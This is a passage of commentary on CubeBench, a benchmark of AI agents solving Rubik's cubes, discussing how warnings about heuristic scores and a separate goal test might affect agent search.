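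Telling the agent what a score measures and where it fails is a sensible precaution, but it still needs testing. CubeBench's conditions differ only in the score, so we can't tell from them whether a better description would help. A useful warning about the layer score would be that it can be 0 even when the cube is one turn from solved. With that warning, GPT-5 might have searched more than two turns ahead before making random turns. A warning could also lead an agent to ignore a helpful score, so an experiment should include both a good score and a bad one.

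Keeping the goal test separate from the score also makes sense logically. The corner table guides parts of the search very well, but an agent that stopped when the table's value reached 0 would almost always stop at an unsolved cube. CubeBench keeps the two separate, but Gao and colleagues didn't vary this, so their results don't measure the benefit. An agent's code should be able to call the goal test directly, especially when the agent sees only pictures.
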